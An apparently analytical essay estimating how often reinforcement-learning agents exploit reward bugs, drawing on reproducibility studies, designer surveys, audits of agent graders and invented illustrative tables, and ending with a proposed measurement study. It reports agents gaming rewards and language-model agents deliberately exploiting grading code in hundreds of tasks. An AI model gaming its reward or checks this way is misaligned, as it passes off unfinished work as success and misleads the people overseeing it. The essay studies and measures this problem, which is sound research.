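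The reproducibility studies that vary the reward change only its scale. DDPG users often multiply every reward by 0.1 to stabilize learning. Islam and colleagues found that agents did much better on HalfCheetah without this scaling, and Henderson and colleagues found a case where multiplying by less than 0.01 stopped the agent from learning. Like the scaling Schulman recommends, these changes don't affect which policy is best, so they can make learning easier or harder but can't create or remove a reward bug.

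Reward clipping is one of the nine details that Engstrom and colleagues listed. It replaces any reward above an upper limit or below a lower limit, often 10 and −10, with the limit itself. Suppose a robot can take a short route that earns 20 points in small steps but carries a 10% risk of a crash costing 100, or a safe route that earns 12. The short route is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so the safe one is better. With the crash penalty clipped to 10, the short route is worth 20 − 1 = 19, so a robot maximizing reward should take it. The designer's reward function was sound, but clipping introduced a reward bug. Engstrom and colleagues had the computing power to test only four of the nine details separately, and clipping was not among them.

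### Runs that nobody listed

An agent that earns less than a fifth of the available reward has not found a loophole that yields high reward, so most of the failures in Tanaka and Mahmood's table must have other causes. In these studies, bad seeds, unsuitable settings and small differences in code were enough to spoil many runs on standard tasks. This supports Irpan's claim that reward hacking is the exception among failures, at least for rewards that many people have already used.

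So a run missing from the curated lists did not necessarily train as intended. Its agent may do the task or may do nothing useful, and useless agents are common even without a reward bug.

It is hard to say how common such failures are outside the benchmarks. A designer who builds her own environment has no published settings to copy, and her code is newer and less tested, so more of her runs may fail than these researchers' did. Fewer may fail, on the other hand, because some benchmark tasks were chosen for their difficulty, and because she can tune her settings to one task, while Tanaka and Mahmood ran each algorithm with fixed settings.

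Projects also fail much less often than runs. If each run independently has a 30% chance of failing, a designer who trains five seeds has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of getting at least one that works. She can publish that agent, and her project will look successful even if two of the five runs failed.

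## Estimating the runs that never reached a list

Krakovna and colleagues' list held around 60 cases in April 2020. Turning that into a rate of exploited runs takes two more numbers, the number of runs that researchers had trained and the share of exploited runs that ended up on the list:

rate = listed cases ÷ (share of exploits listed × runs).

Nobody knows either number, so the ones in this table are invented. It supposes a million runs, and one listed case per exploited run.

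| Share of exploits that reach the list | Exploited runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 60% |

The same 60 cases fit all three rows. With ten million runs, every rate would be a tenth as high.

The editors' selection is the only step on the way to a list that has a published count. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, or roughly one in three. Nobody counted the researchers who had an anecdote but never submitted it, and that loss is probably much larger.

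The length of a list also depends on publicity. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, reports that the list received a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". The new submissions were therefore not a sign that agents had started to cheat more often.

### Chaining the stages

A better estimate starts from the designer's desk and works forward. The share of draft reward functions that have a bug, b, times the share of those bugs that training exploits, e, gives the share of drafts exploited. If the designer notices and fixes a share f of the exploits before the final run, then

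share of final functions exploited = b × e × (1 − f).

The first link has the best evidence. In the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues, 16 of 30 submitted functions were invalid, or 53%. In the driving audit by Knox and colleagues, 7 of 9 published functions ranked a crash above a parked car, or 78%. For samples this small, the Wilson interval gives a sensible range for the true share. With an observed share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

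(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

This gives 36–70% for the grid and 45–94% for the driving functions. The grid figure is a better estimate for drafts, because the students had under an hour, whereas the driving teams had finished tuning. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for possible differences between students working on a toy grid and engineers working on a robot.

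Audits of the programs that grade language-model agents have much larger samples. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which an agent works by typing commands. The researchers asked three leading models to cheat without showing them the grading code. A language model, checked by people, then judged the results and confirmed an exploit in 409 tasks (22%). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites another audit of such tasks, which found 323 of 1,968 (16%) hackable.

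Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way for samples of this size. The choice of tasks matters far more, and a Wilson interval doesn't account for it. In Terminal Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in the first audit, 47 of 89 tasks (53%) had a confirmed exploit. These figures are also minimums, since a task may be exploitable even if a model fails to cheat on it.

No one has measured the second link, e, in ordinary design work. The nearest substitute is the test by Ibarz and colleagues, in which new agents exploited 3 of 9 frozen Atari reward models (33%, interval 12–65%). Using that figure for e assumes that all nine models had a bug. If only six did, e would be 50%. The value of e also varies with the agents' skill and the difficulty of the task.

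A reward bug can also have little effect. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* mentions a preregistered comparison of whether leaky tests harm the training of a model that writes short programs. The difference in the model's score on held-out problems was 0.20 points.

With b at 53% and e at 33%, training exploits about 18% of drafts. Combining the two intervals on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 6% to 36%. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends would exaggerate the uncertainty, because b and e are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

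### Checking the chain against the survey

The survey by Booth and colleagues provides a check, because 7 of 24 practitioners (29%, interval 15–49%) had closed a loophole in their latest project. If training exploits 18% of drafts and a project has four drafts with independent risks, then

1 − (1 − 0.18)⁴ ≈ 55%

of projects should have an exploit at some point. With ten drafts, the figure is 86%.

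Practitioners reported about half the rate that the chain predicts for four drafts. Designers may miss the exploit in about half the projects where one occurs, or they may miss almost none and the 18% estimate per draft may be too high. If they notice every exploit, the survey's 29% implies that training exploits about 8% of drafts at four drafts per project and 3% at ten. The ten-draft figure falls to about 2% at the bottom of the survey's interval.

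The survey counts only exploits that somebody noticed, so an estimate based on it can't distinguish a low e from people often failing to notice exploits. More respondents would narrow the interval around 29% but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The third link, f, is the weakest because no study has followed designers and counted the exploits they missed. Shihab and colleagues report that even purpose-built software missed about a fifth of the hacks that experts had labelled. Most designers have only a video and a reward curve to go on.

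At least one paper has measured how well repair works, again for language-model agents. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that a loop of attack and repair lowered Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, a cut of about 83%. Because these attacks were deliberate, the rates don't measure how many accidental bugs a busy designer removes. They do show that some exploits survive even when people look for them.

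The table therefore uses invented values for f. The columns are the low, middle and high figures for exploited drafts.

| Share of exploits noticed and fixed (invented) | 2% of drafts exploited | 18% | 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The largest entry is 180 times the smallest. The driving audit found no blatant loophole in 19 papers, which gives a Wilson interval of 0–17% and excludes only the top right corner.

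The formula also assumes that a repair never introduces a new bug, and the hammer that the robot hand threw at the nail is a reminder that it can. If each repaired function is as risky as a first draft, and the designer keeps repairing until she sees nothing wrong, the share of final functions exploited becomes

x(1 − f) ÷ (1 − xf),

where x = b × e. In the middle column with f at 80%, this raises 3.6% to 4.2%, a small change beside the other uncertainties.

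### Ranges for drafts, published runs and projects

| What one counts | Range | What sets the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a reward bug | 36–70% | Grid experiment, chance alone |
| Drafts that training exploits | 2–36% | Survey with ten drafts and perfect noticing; top of the chain |
| Final published runs that exploit the reward | 0.1–17% | Lowest table entry; driving audit |
| Projects with an exploit at any stage | 15–83% | Bottom of the survey's interval; every reported plateau due to a faulty reward |

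The most plausible figures for projects are those between 29% and 55%, since they don't depend on every reward bug having been noticed, or on all 13 respondents who changed the reward to help learning having misread an exploit.

The range for published runs counts an exploited reward function as exploited on every seed. If agents find the loophole on only two seeds in five, the rate per run is two fifths of the rate per function. The whole table covers only people who write their own reward functions, so the rates would be lower if they included runs on ready-made scores.

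The driving audit suggests that published reward functions may well have bugs more often than agents exploit them. Audits of the code and audits of the agent's behavior will therefore keep giving very different rates, even when both are accurate.

### What the unlisted runs probably were

Suppose designers train 1,000 runs on draft rewards they wrote themselves, and none of the runs reaches a list. Assume that 30% of the runs without an exploit fail for ordinary reasons, the rate Irpan saw in his ten balancing runs, and that designers notice and fix 80% of exploits.

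| Outcome of the run | Low estimate (2%) | Middle (18%) | High (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as intended | 686 | 574 | 448 |
| Ordinary failure | 294 | 246 | 192 |
| Exploit that the designer noticed and fixed | 16 | 144 | 288 |
| Exploit that nobody noticed | 4 | 36 | 72 |

Runs that trained as intended are the largest group in every column, but that depends on the 30% figure, which could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. At 60%, the middle column would have 492 ordinary failures and 328 runs that trained as intended.

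Exploits are a minority of the failed runs in the low and middle estimates but a majority in the high one, so Irpan's judgement that reward hacking is the exception among failures fits only the first two.

An unnoticed exploit usually looks like a success. In the middle column, 610 runs would look successful after the designers had dealt with the exploits they saw, and 36 of these (6%) would be exploits. The share is below 1% in the low column and about 14% in the high one. These exploits would probably be subtler than the boat going in circles, which anyone watching would catch. They would look more like a car that drives a little too boldly or a robot whose gait is slightly worse than it could be.

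The table also shows what share of exploits would have to reach a list to produce 60 cases. With a million runs in the same proportions, the low column has 20,000 exploited runs, so about one in 330 would have to be listed. The share is one in 3,000 in the middle column and one in 6,000 in the high column. Few people write up strange behaviour, so none of these shares is implausible, and we can't tell from a list's length which column is right.

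### Which way the lists mislead

Irpan comes closest to arguing that striking cases give an exaggerated picture. Yet he also found it useful to imagine deep reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misreads the reward and looks for the laziest solution. A designer can take this approach every time even if exploits appear in only a minority of runs.

Anyone who concludes from this that most runs were fine is assuming that their rewards were sound or that any bugs in them did no harm. The grid experiment counts against the first assumption. The small effect of leaky tests supports the second, but only for one kind of task. The conclusion also assumes that designers recognise exploits, because an exploit mistaken for a success adds to the runs that seem unremarkable.

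Lehman and colleagues make the fullest argument for the opposite view, writing that researchers fix the bugs, refocus their experiments and collapse one-off surprises into a single data point. Knox and colleagues suspect that much the same happens in research on autonomous driving. Krakovna and colleagues write that their list "demonstrates the magnitude of the problem" and how many ways an agent can game an objective.

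A list of exploits shows how many different tricks have been found, but not how often each one occurred. Editors have little reason to print repeats of the same trick, so lists are least informative about the most common exploits. In an invented example, a list has 60 entries, of which ten describe tricks that each occurred in 1,000 runs and fifty describe tricks that each occurred once. The list then represents 10,050 exploited runs, and the ten common tricks account for 99.5% of them.

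That implies a high rate only if most of the fixes in private notebooks were fixes to exploits. But in the survey, changing the reward to help the agent learn was more common than closing a loophole, so a project with ten versions of its reward function may have had few exploits or none.

People who think the lists understate the problem are almost certainly right about the number of exploits, since even the low column has hundreds of exploited runs for every listed case. Irpan's side has the better case about the typical run. Sixty stories of cheating agents leave out the robot that walked to the door and the one that stood still, and those two outcomes cover more than half of all runs in every column.

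### A study that would supply the missing links

The missing measurements are e, f and the share of exploits that anyone reports. A study could measure all three by recording every version of the reward function in a sample of projects, starting before the first training run.

Some studies offer partial models for such an estimate. Booth and colleagues kept every function that their 30 participants tried, but each participant worked for only an hour. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of language-model agents across 147 environments, and its appendix on reward hacking covers leaked reference answers, lookup tables and similar tricks. During training, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, an average of 2.7 each. Few of these fixes would be entertaining enough to appear on a list. The count doesn't give a rate of exploits,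 because a fix can concern a fault that no agent had used, and it leaves out faults that the developers missed.

The proposed study would work as follows:

- Researchers enrol projects at the planning stage, from companies as well as universities, so that abandoned projects stay in the sample. They enrol projects with ready-made rewards as a separate group.
- Software stores each version of the reward function and, for every run, the seed, settings, return, task metric and a few videos.
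- When a designer changes the reward, she picks a reason from a short menu: she saw an exploit, learning was too slow, she found a coding error, or she changed her mind about the task.
- Raters who don't know her answers watch a random sample of runs, including the ones that look successful.
- For suspicious behaviour, the researchers compare its return with the return of a minimally corrected version, as Knox and colleagues propose.
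- At the end, they retrain on the final reward with a stronger algorithm and for longer, to look for loopholes that the first agent was too weak to find.

Selecting videos at random takes little effort, and the project website *Goal Misgeneralization*, about agents that learn the wrong goal, already links to randomly selected videos beside the cherry-picked ones.

Two sets of observers make it possible to estimate the exploits that neither saw. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If designers flag 40 exploited runs in the sample, raters flag 30, and 20 runs are on both lists, then the estimated total is

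40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the two groups found 50 of an estimated 60 exploits, so both missed about ten, and the designers noticed two thirds of the total. The method assumes that the groups miss exploits independently, which isn't quite true, because a fault that doesn't show on video, such as excessive force on a patient's arm, is hard for both to notice. This would make the estimate too low, which is one reason for the comparison of returns and the longer retraining.

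The researchers would need about 316 projects to estimate a rate near 29% to within five percentage points, or 79 to within ten. They would need about 370 final functions to estimate a rate of 4% among them to within two points.

Drafts are more plentiful, but drafts from one project share a task and an author, so they carry less information than the same number of independent drafts. If 100 projects supply ten drafts each and the correlation between drafts in a project is 0.3, the 1,000 drafts are worth

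1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 270

independent ones. That would still place an exploited share of 18% to within about five points, compared with the present range of 2% to 36%.

The study would somewhat change what it measures. A designer who has to give a reason for each revision may think harder about her reward, and companies might enrol only the projects they don't mind showing. To check whether the menu matters, the software could hide it from a random half of the projects and record only their code versions. If designers in that half revised their rewards just as often as the others, and the raters found just as many exploits, the menu would have had little effect.
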